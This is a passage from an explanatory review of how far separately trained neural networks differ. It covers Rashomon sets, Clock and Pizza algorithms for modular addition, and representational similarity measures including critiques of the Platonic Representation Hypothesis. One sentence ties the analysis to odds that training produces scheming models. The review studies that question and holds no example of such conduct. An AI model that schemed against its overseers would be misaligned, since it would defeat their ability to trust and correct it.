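the chance that a model drawn at random from $\rho$ is near-best. If the class is finite and every model has equal weight, this is just the number of near-best models divided by the number of models.

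Most model classes are infinite, so the share of near-best models depends on how the models are weighted. Suppose a bank considers only rules of the form "lend if income is above $t$", with $t$ anywhere from 1 to 100 thousand dollars, and the near-best rules are those with $t$ between 10 and 20 thousand. If every dollar of the range has equal weight, the near-best share is 10/99, or about 10%. If equal percentage increases in $t$ have equal weight, as on a logarithmic scale, the share is $\log 2/\log 100$, or about 15%, even though the rules, data and errors are the same.

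Models with many parameters pose a further problem, because different parameter settings can give exactly the same predictions. Semenova and colleagues give the example of an equation that includes both age in years and age in days. One can shift weight from one term to the other without changing any prediction, so counting parameter settings counts the same model many times.

Their solution is to count patterns of predictions instead. The *pattern Rashomon ratio* is the number of different prediction patterns that near-best models produce on the dataset, divided by the number that the whole class can produce. Very flexible classes can produce any pattern, so with $n$ people and an error margin $\varepsilon$ the ratio approaches

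$$\frac{\sum_{i \le \varepsilon n} \binom{n}{i}}{2^n}.$$

With ten borrowers and a 20% margin, 56 of the 1,024 possible patterns are near-best, or about 5.5%. With 100 borrowers and the same margin, the number of near-best patterns rises to about $7 \times 10^{20}$, but their share of the total falls to less than one billionth.

The ratio also changes with the model class. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) calculated both kinds of ratio for 19 datasets, using decision trees and linear models, and found that both fell as the class became more complex. Semenova and colleagues estimated ratios for 38 datasets by sampling decision trees seven levels deep. They called ratios of around $10^{-37}$ or $10^{-38}$ per cent large, and those of $10^{-40}$ per cent or less small.

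They see a large ratio as good news. On the datasets with the largest ratios, five standard learning methods got similar results, and the models did about as well on new data as on the training data. They think this is because good models are easier to find when there are more of them, and because a large set is more likely to include a simple one.

### Models that exist and models that training reaches

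A Rashomon set contains every model in a class that performs nearly as well as the best one, even models that training is very unlikely to produce. A training recipe's outcome distribution gives the probability that the recipe produces each model. A recipe may produce only a few members of the set, and some far more often than others.

Suppose the bank's recipe returns the income model for 98% of seeds, the savings model for 2%, and the credit-history model for none. All three models are near-best, so ambiguity across the Rashomon set is still 50%. But retraining could change the predictions only for borrowers 1 and 3.

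Even their predictions would rarely change. If a share $p_i$ of runs predicts that borrower $i$ will repay, two independent runs disagree about that borrower with probability $2p_i(1-p_i)$. This is about 4% for borrowers 1 and 3 and zero for the other eight, so two runs would disagree on about 0.8% of predictions on average. If the recipe returned each of the three models equally often, two runs would disagree on 22% on average. Ambiguity is the same for both recipes, because it counts a borrower the same way whether one model disagrees with the rest or the models split evenly.

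Marx and colleagues found a gap of this kind in real data. They searched all linear models for the rearrest data and also fitted 1,100 linear models with logistic regression, a standard method, varying only the penalties that discourage large coefficients. Among the near-best of these 1,100, discrepancy was 7% and ambiguity was 10%, compared with 17% and 44% in the full search. They warn that such a collection can reveal conflicting predictions but cannot rule them out. The experiment varied the penalties rather than the seed, but it shows that ordinary training can miss most of the conflict that the model class allows.

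To test the effect of randomness, Apicella and colleagues trained networks on each of five datasets, 100 with different starting weights, 100 with a different data order, 100 with different dropout and 100 with all three changed. They kept the networks whose accuracy was close to the best in their group. They note that this method finds only the near-best models that their training procedures reached.

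On the three tabular datasets, changing the starting weights tended to produce fewer near-best networks than changing the data order or dropout, but those networks disagreed more with each other. The number of good models was therefore a poor guide to how different they were. The source of randomness made much less difference on the two image datasets. Data order mattered about as much as starting weights in Li and colleagues' parentheses task, so starting weights do not always matter most.

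Ambiguity reached about 50% on the CIFAR-10 pictures, but a picture counts as ambiguous if just one near-best network labels it differently, so two typical networks disagree far less often. Which networks count as near-best is also partly luck. The strictest margin was 0.1 percentage points, and one test set had only 1,000 examples, so a single extra mistake could exclude a network.

Large Rashomon sets show that many models can fit the data about equally well, but not that training produces many of them. In the odds given earlier for schemers against other models, a list of the goals that fit the training data is evidence about $N_S/N_O$ but not about $w_S/w_O$.

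If Mingard and collaborators are right about how SGD behaves, the natural choice of $\rho$ for the Rashomon ratio is the distribution of models produced by randomly initializing the weights. Each near-best model would then count roughly in proportion to how often training produces it.

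## Do networks that solve the same task learn the same algorithm?

Two near-best models can give the same answers but compute them differently. To find out whether separately trained networks do this, researchers have to work out how each one computes its answers, which is easiest for small networks trained on simple mathematics. The case they understand best is *modular addition*, adding two numbers and taking the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, the modulus. On a clock, the modulus is 12, so a three-hour meeting that starts at 10 ends at 1.

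Modular addition suits the question because it has so few inputs that researchers can check a network's answer to every one. With a modulus of 59, there are only 59 × 59 = 3,481 pairs of numbers to add. Two networks that get them all right give the same answer to every possible input.

### Numbers on a circle

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers on 80% of these sums and tested them on the rest. Such a network starts by looking up an *embedding* for each number, which is a list of adjustable values (128 of them in the standard version). The embeddings start out random, but in many trained networks they form circles. If $p$ is the modulus, the number $a$ sits at the point

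$$E_a = \big(\cos(w a),\ \sin(w a)\big), \qquad w = \frac{2\pi k}{p}.$$

The whole number $k$ is the circle's *frequency*, and it sets how far apart consecutive numbers are. With a modulus of 12 and $k=1$, consecutive numbers are 30° apart, as on a clock. With $k=5$, they are 150° apart, but the twelve numbers still fill the same twelve positions.

The rest of the network uses two points on the circle to give every possible answer $c$ a score, then outputs the answer with the highest score. Zhong and colleagues describe two ways of computing the scores.

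The *Clock* algorithm, which Neel Nanda and colleagues had found earlier, adds the two angles. It uses the standard identities

$$\cos(wa+wb) = \cos wa\,\cos wb - \sin wa\,\sin wb,$$
$$\sin(wa+wb) = \sin wa\,\cos wb + \cos wa\,\sin wb,$$

and then compares the resulting point with the position of each possible answer. The score is

$$Q_{\text{Clock}}(c) = \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big),$$

which is highest when $c$ is the correct sum. The identities multiply values that come from $a$ by values that come from $b$. A transformer's attention can do this multiplication.

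The *Pizza* algorithm avoids the multiplication by averaging the two points. Their midpoint is

$$\frac{E_a+E_b}{2} = \cos\!\Big(\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\Big)\cdot\Big(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\Big).$$

All pairs with the same sum therefore have midpoints on one line through the centre of the circle, and the lines for different sums divide the disc like the cuts in a pizza. The line's angle is half the angle of the answer, so the network has to double it. It can do so approximately with absolute values, because $|\cos t|-|\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$. Absolute values are easy for these networks, since their neurons output the input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The resulting score is approximately

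$$Q_{\text{Pizza}}(c) \approx \Big|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\Big|\,\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big).$$

### One sum, worked both ways

For 10 + 3 with a modulus of 12 and $k=1$, 10 maps to the point (0.5, −0.866) at 300°, and 3 maps to (0, 1) at 90°.

The Clock algorithm multiplies and gets a cosine of 0.5 × 0 − (−0.866) × 1 = 0.866 and a sine of (−0.866) × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. These give the point at 30°, the position of the number 1.

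The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint, (0.25, 0.067), which lies at an angle of 15°. To double the angle, it computes a new horizontal coordinate, 0.25 − 0.067 = 0.183, and a new vertical coordinate, (|0.25 + 0.067| − |0.25 − 0.067|)/√2 = 0.095. The new point lies at about 27°. Exact doubling would give 30°, but the nearest number is still 1.

| Possible answer | Clock score | Pizza score |
|---|---|---|
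| 0 | 0.87 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.17 |

Both algorithms pick 1, but the Pizza algorithm does so by a much smaller margin, because 10 and 3 are nearly opposite each other on the circle and their midpoint is close to the centre. If two numbers are exactly opposite, their midpoint is the centre, so the Pizza algorithm cannot distinguish 1 + 7 = 8 from 2 + 8 = 10 using one circle.

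Networks get round this by using several circles at once. One of the Pizza networks had circles with frequencies 17, 3 and 44. Two numbers that differ by 10 are 183° apart on the circle with frequency 3, which shrinks the score there to about 3% of its full size. On the circle with frequency 17 they are only 43° apart, and the score is 93% of its full size. Adding up the scores from all the circles gives the correct answer.

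### How to tell a Clock from a Pizza

Zhong and colleagues compared a standard transformer with one whose attention they had set to always give both numbers equal weight. Both solved the task and had circular embeddings, but several tests showed that they used the circles differently.

One test slightly changes the embedding of $a$, then that of $b$, and compares the effects on an answer's score. The two effects should match in the Pizza algorithm, which uses only the midpoint of the two embeddings, but they generally differ in the Clock algorithm. The fixed-attention network scored 99.37% and the standard one 33.36%, where 100% is a perfect match.

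Another test uses the score a network gives the correct answer, which reflects its confidence. This score depends on the difference between $a$ and $b$ in the Pizza formula but not in the Clock formula. The researchers divided the score's variation among sums with the same difference by its variation among all sums. A ratio near zero means that the difference explains nearly all the variation. The ratio was 0.17 for the fixed-attention network and 0.85 for the standard one.

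They also removed most of the embedding, keeping only some of the circles. With one circle, the fixed-attention network got 32.8% of sums right, and it failed completely for certain differences between $a$ and $b$, as the Pizza formula predicts. With three circles it got 91.4%. The standard network got 100% with three circles, and its accuracy did not depend on the difference. When they fitted both formulas to the fixed-attention network's scores, one circle at a time, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation and the Clock formula about 75%.

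### What the architecture decides and what the seed decides

The two networks differed in architecture, so the comparison does not show that chance alone can turn a Clock into a Pizza. To see what controls the switch, Zhong and colleagues blended the two designs. They replaced the attention weights $M$ with

$$M' = \alpha M + (1-\alpha)J,$$

where $J$ gives both numbers equal weight and the "attention rate" $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1. They then trained many networks with random attention rates. Among networks with circular embeddings, a low rate gave the Pizza algorithm and a high rate gave the Clock algorithm, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. The boundary moved to higher rates in wider networks. Near it, some networks may mix the two, with some circles working as Clocks and others as Pizzas.

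The abstract of *The Clock and the Pizza* attributes the variety of algorithms to small changes in both settings and starting weights. But the main experiments varied the attention rate from run to run, so they can't show how often a change of seed alone would switch the algorithm. The clearest hint that it can is that Zhong and colleagues obtained a Pizza network "after several tries" using a very wide network with full attention, a setup that normally favours the Clock.

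Clock and Pizza also account for only a minority of the solutions. Circular embeddings appeared in 34% of the one-layer networks that solved the task and in 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. The other networks arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left the study of those networks' algorithms for future work.

Chance has a clearer effect on which circles a network uses. With a modulus of 59, there are 29 different frequencies, since $k$ and $59-k$ give mirror images of the same circle. At any of these frequencies, the correct sum gets the highest Clock score, so a network with three circles could use any of 3,654 sets of frequencies. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that the circles grow from patterns that happen to be in the starting weights.

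The starting weights can also decide whether a circle forms at all. Muşat (2024), in *Clustering and Alignment*, trained small networks on addition modulo 17, with each number embedded as a point on a plane. The experiment used 100 random initialisations for each of four values of weight decay. Depending on the value, 0, 1, 12 or 18 of the 100 networks formed circles. The others mostly formed grids, often with flaws. At the setting that produced 18 circles, the circular networks got 60.4% of held-out sums right on average, compared with 46.7% for the others. These networks were too small to solve the task fully, so they differed in their answers as well as their structure.

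Muşat then replaced the network with a simulation in which 17 particles, one for each number, push and pull on each other. These forces approximated the effect of training on the embeddings. Of 100 random starting arrangements, 17 ended as circles and 83 as grids. Every run followed the same rules, so the starting positions alone determined which structure appeared.

### Matrices or cosets?

The Clock algorithm also works on tasks other than computing remainders. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) studies networks trained on *group composition*. A group is a set of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the 120 ways of reordering five objects. The network receives two reorderings, $a$ and $b$, and must output the single reordering that has the same effect as doing both.

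Chughtai and colleagues proposed that networks solve this by multiplying matrices. Mathematicians can assign a matrix $\rho(g)$ to every reordering $g$ so that multiplying matrices matches combining reorderings, $\rho(a)\rho(b)=\rho(ab)$. (They call such an assignment a "representation", which is a different idea from a representation inside a network.) The proposed algorithm looks up the matrices for $a$ and $b$, multiplies them, and scores each answer $c$ by

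$$\operatorname{tr}\big(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c^{-1})\big),$$

where $c^{-1}$ is the reordering that undoes $c$, and tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The score is highest when $c$ is the correct answer, because $c^{-1}$ then cancels the combined reordering exactly. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations by the angle $wa$, and the formula gives $2\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which is twice the Clock score.

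The 120 reorderings have several families of matrices, just as modular addition has several frequencies. The simplest useful family gives each reordering the number +1 if it takes an even number of swaps and −1 if it takes an odd number. The others use matrices of size four, five or six. In the network that Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely, the ±1 family and one of the size-four families explained 84.8% of the variation in the scores. When they removed the size-four family's product $\rho(ab)$ from the neurons, the loss rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing.

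Chughtai and colleagues then trained 50 networks that differed only in seed. Most used two families, typically the same two as the first network, but some used other families or more than two. None used the size-six family. They concluded that *weak universality* holds, meaning that all the networks follow one general algorithm, but *strong universality* does not, because the particular matrices and the order in which they appear during training vary between runs. The seed alone changed both the number of parallel copies and their content.

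Other researchers disagreed about the algorithm itself. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025), Dashiell Stander and colleagues examined networks trained on reorderings under identical conditions and found circuits based on *cosets* instead of matrix multiplication. McCracken and colleagues consider the claim that networks universally multiply matrices refuted.

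A smaller group divides a larger group that contains it into equal blocks called cosets. For example, sorting the 120 reorderings of five objects by where they send the first object gives five blocks of 24, and sorting them by where they send the second object gives five different blocks. A circuit that worked out which block contains the answer for each of the five objects would leave only one possible answer, without multiplying any matrices.

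Such a dispute is hard to settle by looking at a network, because one computation can fit both descriptions. In the ±1 family, Chughtai and colleagues traced the calculation neuron by neuron. One neuron fires when both reorderings are even and another when both are odd, and in either case the combined reordering is even. They read this as multiplying signs, since (+1)(+1) and (−1)(−1) both equal +1. But the even and odd reorderings each form a coset, so the same neurons also detect which coset the answer is in.

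The evidence for the larger matrices is more open to interpretation. Removing a component shows that the network depends on the information in it, but not how the network produced that information. Chughtai and colleagues followed the multiplication step in detail only for the ±1 family, and expected the larger matrices to work similarly. They also noticed that their network's embeddings clustered into cosets when plotted, but were cautious about this because the plotting method has a random element and the cosets changed from run to run. Researchers looking for matrices will test for matrices, and a good fit on those tests doesn't rule out an explanation they haven't tested.

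### One algorithm behind the variety

McCracken and colleagues argue that much of the apparent variety comes from describing the networks in too much detail. They propose that Clock networks, Pizza networks and coset circuits all carry out one abstract algorithm based on the Chinese remainder theorem.

The theorem says that one can identify a number from its remainders. Suppose the answer to a sum modulo 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The first condition allows 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is on both lists. Each list is a coset, so applying the theorem means intersecting cosets.

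This doesn't work directly for a modulus of 59, because 59 is prime. McCracken and colleagues therefore define *approximate cosets*, which are sets of numbers that sit close together on a particular circle. On the circle with frequency 17, the nearest neighbours of 0 are 7 and 52, followed by 14 and 45. On the circle with frequency 3, they are 20 and 39, followed by 19 and 40. If a sum's answer lies in both {45, 52, 0, 7, 14} and {40, 20, 0, 39, 19}, it must be 0. Real neurons fire on wider sets than these, and more strongly near the middle, so networks usually need more than two frequencies.

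McCracken and colleagues also calculated how many. They add up Clock-like scores from $m$ circles with randomly chosen frequencies, and prove that the correct answer beats every other answer by more than $\delta m$, with probability at least $\rho$, if

$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta)-1},$$

where $n$ is the modulus. With $n=59$, $\delta=0.1$ and $\rho=0.5$, four circles are enough. If the modulus is ten times larger, six are enough. The number grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and McCracken and colleagues found the same kind of growth in trained networks. This also helps explain why the particular frequencies vary so much between seeds, since a handful chosen at random will often do.

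To test the idea, they replaced the activity of individual neurons with simple waves. Networks with one to four layers still got every sum right across many settings, though deeper transformers also needed waves that depend directly on $a+b$. When the modulus was 66, which is not prime, the networks favoured frequencies that correspond to exact cosets.

The extension to reorderings is less secure. McCracken and colleagues did not train networks on that task. They rely on the coset circuits that Stander's team found, and they present the general version for all groups as a conjecture. They also found that networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embeddings use about $n/2$ frequencies instead of a handful. They do not know why, and leave open the possibility that these networks learn something that nobody has noticed.

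A follow-up by several of the same researchers argues that Clock and Pizza hardly differ. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined the signals that reach the first layer of neurons. If each neuron responds to both numbers in the same way, the neurons together receive only the midpoint, as in the Pizza algorithm. They also found this pattern in a Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. After examining hundreds of trained networks, they concluded that the Clock algorithm is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

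Their own measurements make the conclusion less clear-cut. They compared the two kinds of network with a statistic that is zero when two distributions are identical. The distance was only about 0.02 to 0.03 for the inputs that activate neurons most, but about 0.77 for the test of whether changing $a$ and changing $b$ have the same effect. A few neurons in networks with ordinary attention also responded directly to $a+b$, as a Clock would.

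Part of the disagreement is over definitions. Zhong and colleagues identified the Pizza algorithm by the pattern in its output scores rather than by the exact circuit, because many circuits produce that pattern. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues looked at the signals entering the first layer. Neither method is wrong, but they can classify the same network differently.

### When are two networks the same?

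McCracken and colleagues compare their abstract algorithm to breadth-first search, which explores a network of connected points by visiting all the near ones before the far ones. Two breadth-first search programs can compile to very different machine code if one stores the points in a linked list and the other in a queue, so whether they count as the same program depends on the level of description.

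The same is true of networks that solve modular addition:

| Level of description | Two seeds, same recipe | Clock network and Pizza network |
|---|---|---|
| Individual weights | Different | Different |
| Frequencies of the circles | Usually different | Usually different |
| How the network combines two points | Usually the same, if both form circles | Different (Zhong and colleagues) or nearly the same (Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues) |
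| Approximate Chinese remainder theorem | Same (McCracken and colleagues) | Same (McCracken and colleagues) |
| Answers to all possible sums | Same | Same |

The right level of description depends on the purpose. The abstract algorithm explains why networks with different frequencies all succeed, but it leaves out how they respond to losing circles. With only one circle left, a Pizza network fails on numbers that are nearly opposite each other on that circle, while a Clock network does not. Predicting the effect of removing circles therefore requires knowing which algorithm the network uses and, for a Pizza network, which frequencies remain.

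A claim that training can produce many different solutions means little unless it specifies whether the solutions differ in their mechanisms or in their answers. The 3,654 sets of three frequencies are all different mechanisms, but they give the same answers. Counting them as separate outcomes would be like counting every way an equation can split one effect between age in years and age in days.

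Li and colleagues' parentheses networks could disagree on new strings because their training data left out the cases that separate the two rules. Modular addition has no such cases, since a Clock network and a Pizza network can each get all 3,481 sums right while computing them differently. A difference in mechanism therefore does not by itself imply a difference in behaviour on new inputs. Showing that the difference matters requires finding an input on which the two mechanisms give different answers.

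## Do separately trained networks form the same internal representations?

Researchers cannot yet work out a large language model's calculations as fully as those of a small modular-addition network, but they can make a cruder comparison between networks of any size. When a network processes an input, its neurons produce a pattern of activity, which is the network's *representation* of that input. Researchers can record two networks' representations of the same inputs and measure how similar they are.

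### Comparing networks whose neurons do not match

Comparing neuron 1 in one network with neuron 1 in the other would be pointless, because the numbering is arbitrary. Shuffling the neurons in a layer, along with the weights that connect to them, gives a network that computes exactly the same thing. Two networks can also spread the same information over their neurons in different ways. Suppose a layer with two neurons responds to three inputs as follows:

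| Input | Activity in network A | Activity in network B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) |
| 3 | (−1, −1) | (0, −1.41) |

Neither neuron in B behaves like a neuron in A. But if we plot each input's activities as a point, B's three points are A's three points rotated by 45°, so the distances between inputs are the same in both networks.

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, therefore compared pairs of inputs instead of neurons. For each pair, they took the dot product of the two activity patterns, multiplying them neuron by neuron and adding up the results. In both networks in the example, the dot product is 0 for inputs 1 and 2, and −1 for each of the other two pairs.

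Their measure, *centred kernel alignment* (CKA), scores how well the two sets of dot products agree. Let $X$ be a table of A's activity with one row per input and one column per neuron, after subtracting each neuron's average, and let $Y$ be the same for B. The simplest version is

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\mathsf T}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\mathsf T}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\mathsf T}Y\rVert_F},$$

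where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA is 1 for the two networks above, and 0 if no neuron in one network correlates with any neuron in the other.

CKA ignores rotations and changes of overall scale, but it is affected by stretching some directions more than others. Some older measures ignored uneven stretching too. Kornblith and colleagues proved that such measures give the same score to every layer with at least as many neurons as there are test inputs, so they are uninformative for those layers.

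Centered kernel alignment (CKA), a measure of how similar two representations are, could match each layer of a network with its counterpart in another network of the same design trained from different starting weights. Older measures failed to do this. Wider networks were more similar to each other than narrower ones were. Early layers were also similar in networks trained on different datasets, but later layers were not.

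*Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap* is a less demanding measure. It checks only whether two networks agree about which inputs are most alike. Let $N_k^A(i)$ be the $k$ inputs closest to input $i$ in network A, and define $N_k^B(i)$ similarly. Over $n$ inputs, the score is the average share of neighbours that the two networks have in common:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_k^A(i)\cap N_k^B(i)|}{k}.$$

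Suppose two networks process six photographs, and $k$ is 2. Network A keeps the animals and vehicles well apart. Network B does too, except that it puts the wolf close to the truck because both photographs were taken in snow.

| Photograph | Nearest two in A | Nearest two in B | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | dog, wolf | dog, wolf | 2 |
| Dog | cat, wolf | cat, wolf | 2 |
| Wolf | dog, cat | dog, truck | 1 |
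| Truck | bus, car | bus, wolf | 1 |
| Bus | truck, car | truck, car | 2 |
| Car | bus, truck | bus, truck | 2 |

The networks share 10 of 12 neighbours, a score of 0.83. With $k$ neighbours for each of $n$ inputs, two unrelated networks would share an average fraction of $k/(n-1)$ by chance. That is 0.4 here, but less than 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs.

### Neurons that recur across seeds

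Although neurons do not line up by number, some might still have a counterpart somewhere in another network. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) looked for counterparts by pairing single neurons, predicting one neuron from a few in the other network, and matching groups of neurons with groups. Later researchers summarise the result as networks learning the same low-dimensional subspaces but not the same individual neurons. Networks A and B above are an extreme case.

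Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, did the same for language. They took five copies of GPT-2, an early language model, that differed only in seed, and ran 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of text through them. For every neuron in one copy, they found the neuron in each other copy whose activity correlated most with its own. They then repeated the search after randomly rotating the other copy's neurons, and subtracted the resulting correlation from the original one. They called a neuron *universal* if the difference, averaged over the other copies, exceeded 0.5.

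About 1.3% of the neurons in the medium-sized GPT-2 (1,253 of 98,304) passed the cut-off of 0.5. The share was similar in a small model from another family, Pythia, and 4.16% in the small GPT-2. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the cut-off is a convention, so the exact percentages matter less than how small they are. They varied only the seed because they expected that to be the smallest change, so 1–5% is a rough upper bound for networks that differ in more than the seed.

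The universal neurons usually had a clear function. Some fired on words starting with a particular letter, one fired when the previous token contained a comma, and one fired in medical text. Another lowered the probability that the next token would be a number between 1700 and 2050, usually a year. A follow-up, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), found that such neurons appear early in training, that over 80% of them remain universal at later stages, and that disabling them significantly increases the loss.

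The other 95–99% of neurons may still carry information that the five copies share, since individual neurons may not match even when two networks' representations are identical up to a rotation. Larger patterns seem to recur. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) mapped the internal structure of four small language models trained from different seeds and found very similar overall layouts, though the details differed.

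### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) goes well beyond seeds, arguing that networks trained on different data, for different purposes, and even on different kinds of data are converging on one way of representing the world. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only shadows of real things. On this view, pictures and text are like the shadows, and large models are recovering the reality behind them.

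Their evidence came partly from 78 image models that differed in design, training objective and dataset. They grouped the models by how many of a standard set of visual tasks each did well, then measured the neighbour overlap within each group. The models that solved the most tasks had the most similar representations.

Huh and colleagues also compared image models with language models, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. The score was high if pictures that the image model represented similarly had captions that the language model represented similarly. Language models that predicted text better agreed more with the image models, but the highest score was only 0.16 out of a possible 1. They leave open whether the shortfall from 1 is noise or a real difference.

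"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect networks to converge on the same representations. Each additional task rules out some representations, so fewer work for many tasks than for a few. Larger models can represent more functions, so if one representation is best, they are more likely to be able to learn it. And networks are biased towards simple solutions, so even when a large model could fit the data in many ways, different runs should tend towards the same simple ones.

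Huh and colleagues also show mathematically how pictures and captions could lead to one representation. They consider networks that learn to tell whether two observations occurred close together in time. For such a network, the ideal dot product of observations $a$ and $b$ is, up to a constant,

$$\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)},$$

where $P(a,b)$ is the probability of seeing both within a short window. This compares how often they occur together with how often they would by chance. If each event in the world produces exactly one picture and one caption, these probabilities are the same for pictures and captions, so both networks arrive at the same dot products. Real captions leave things out, as Huh and colleagues acknowledge. They also expect no convergence between narrow systems that do different jobs, such as predicting protein structures and keeping a car in its lane.

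### Similarity scores that grow with model size

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that larger models get higher similarity scores even when they have nothing in common. A rise in scores with model size is therefore not, by itself, evidence of convergence.

Width, the number of neurons in a layer, raises the CKA score of unrelated layers. With many neurons and few inputs, some patterns match by chance, and CKA adds up these matches. Two layers of pure random noise with $d$ neurons each score about $d/(n+d)$ on $n$ inputs. With 1,024 inputs, that is about 0.11 for layers of 128 neurons and about 0.5 for layers of 1,024. The chance level for neighbour overlap, $k/(n-1)$, doesn't depend on width.

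Depth can also inflate similarity scores. Researchers rarely know which layers of two models correspond, so they compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 4-layer models give 16 comparisons, and two 32-layer models give 1,024. The highest of 1,024 chance scores will usually be higher than the highest of 16.

Gröger and colleagues correct both problems by measuring what chance would produce. They shuffle the captions so that each picture is paired with the wrong one, recompute the scores for every pair of layers, and keep the highest. After repeating this many times, they find the threshold $\tau$ that chance exceeds only 5% of the time, and rescale the real score $s$:

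$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\ 0\right).$$

A raw score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2, and anything below the threshold becomes 0.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of image and language models, using the same kind of Wikipedia data as Huh and colleagues. Before the correction, CKA rose with the language model's ability, with a correlation of 0.86. Afterwards the correlation was 0.45, and the calibrated scores showed no systematic increase with model size. For neighbour overlap, the correlation stayed near 0.85. The models increasingly agreed about which inputs were neighbours, but not about how far apart the neighbours were. Gröger and colleagues call this narrower claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, and present it as a refinement of the Platonic one. They also note that similarity has no natural scale, so their method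 can provide evidence of agreement beyond chance but can't show that models are converging on a single representation.

### Which kind of similarity survives

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison changes two things at once. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. So the trend might disappear under CKA because CKA is global or because it depends on distances.

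To separate the two, You and colleagues needed a global measure that ignores distances. For each network, they found the set of links with the shortest total length that connects all the inputs, then calculated the fraction of links that two networks had in common. In the photograph example, network A might link cat–dog, dog–wolf, truck–bus and bus–car, and join the two groups with a cat–car link. Network B might have the same first four links but join the groups with a wolf–truck link. The networks share four of their five links, so the score is 0.8.

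On 204 pairs of image and language models, this global score also rose with model size after the same correction for chance. The global and neighbour scores ranked the pairs almost identically (correlation 0.968). You et al. then gave less credit for a shared link if its length differed between the two models. With a mild penalty, the neighbour score kept 85.6% of its value and the global score 83.0%. With a stronger penalty, which removed about 60% of a link's credit for a 10% difference in length, they kept 39.2% and 34.9% respectively. Any such penalty lowers the scores, but the rise with model size also flattened, which is more informative. Distances seem to matter more than scale, though the linking measure is only one way of describing global structure.

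*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) raises a separate objection, that the ten nearest neighbours of a picture may not be very similar to it when the collection has only 1,024 pictures. When the collection was enlarged to 15 million, the overlap between an image model's nearest neighbours and a language model's fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a large collection, the image model might match a car with another car in the same pose, while the language model matches it with the same make of car in any pose, so their neighbours can differ even though both matches are sensible.

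*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that the drop is partly due to the measure itself, because ten neighbours cover a much smaller region in a larger collection, making the same score a stricter test. When Koepke and colleagues set the neighbourhood at 1% of the collection instead, agreement stayed stable. They conclude that pictures and text share broad categories but not fine detail. That would also apply to the results of Gröger and colleagues and You and colleagues, whose image tests used only 1,024 pairs.

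The most relevant result for two runs of one recipe is a control comparison by Koepke and colleagues, in which two models of the same kind, such as two image models, kept agreeing as the collection grew. Fine-grained convergence therefore failed between pictures and text, which is little evidence about whether two language models with different seeds organise fine detail alike. Models that share a recipe can still differ in their output probabilities. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that the output probabilities of larger models came back together late in training, while those of smaller models never did.

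### When the measuring tool has its own seed

Similarity scores measure how alike two networks' representations are, but don't identify the concepts they share. To find those concepts, many researchers use a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network trained on the activity of a larger one. It learns thousands of "features" and rebuilds each pattern of activity from just a few of them. Ideally, each feature stands for something a person can recognise, whereas a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

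The autoencoder also starts from random weights, and Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested whether that matters in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained two autoencoders, each with about 32,000 features, on one layer of the small language model Pythia, using the same data in the same order and changing only the seed. Each feature has one set of weights that detects it and another that rebuilds the layer's activity from it. Paulo and Belrose paired features across the two autoencoders to make these weights as similar as possible, once for each set. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 out of 1.

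"Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features" found that autoencoders trained on the same language model from different random seeds shared only 42% of their features. The share was 30% for autoencoders with 131,000 features trained on a larger model, Llama 3 8B. Among nine autoencoders trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the others. Some of the unmatched features were easy to interpret, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, so a single autoencoder misses meaningful features that another would find.

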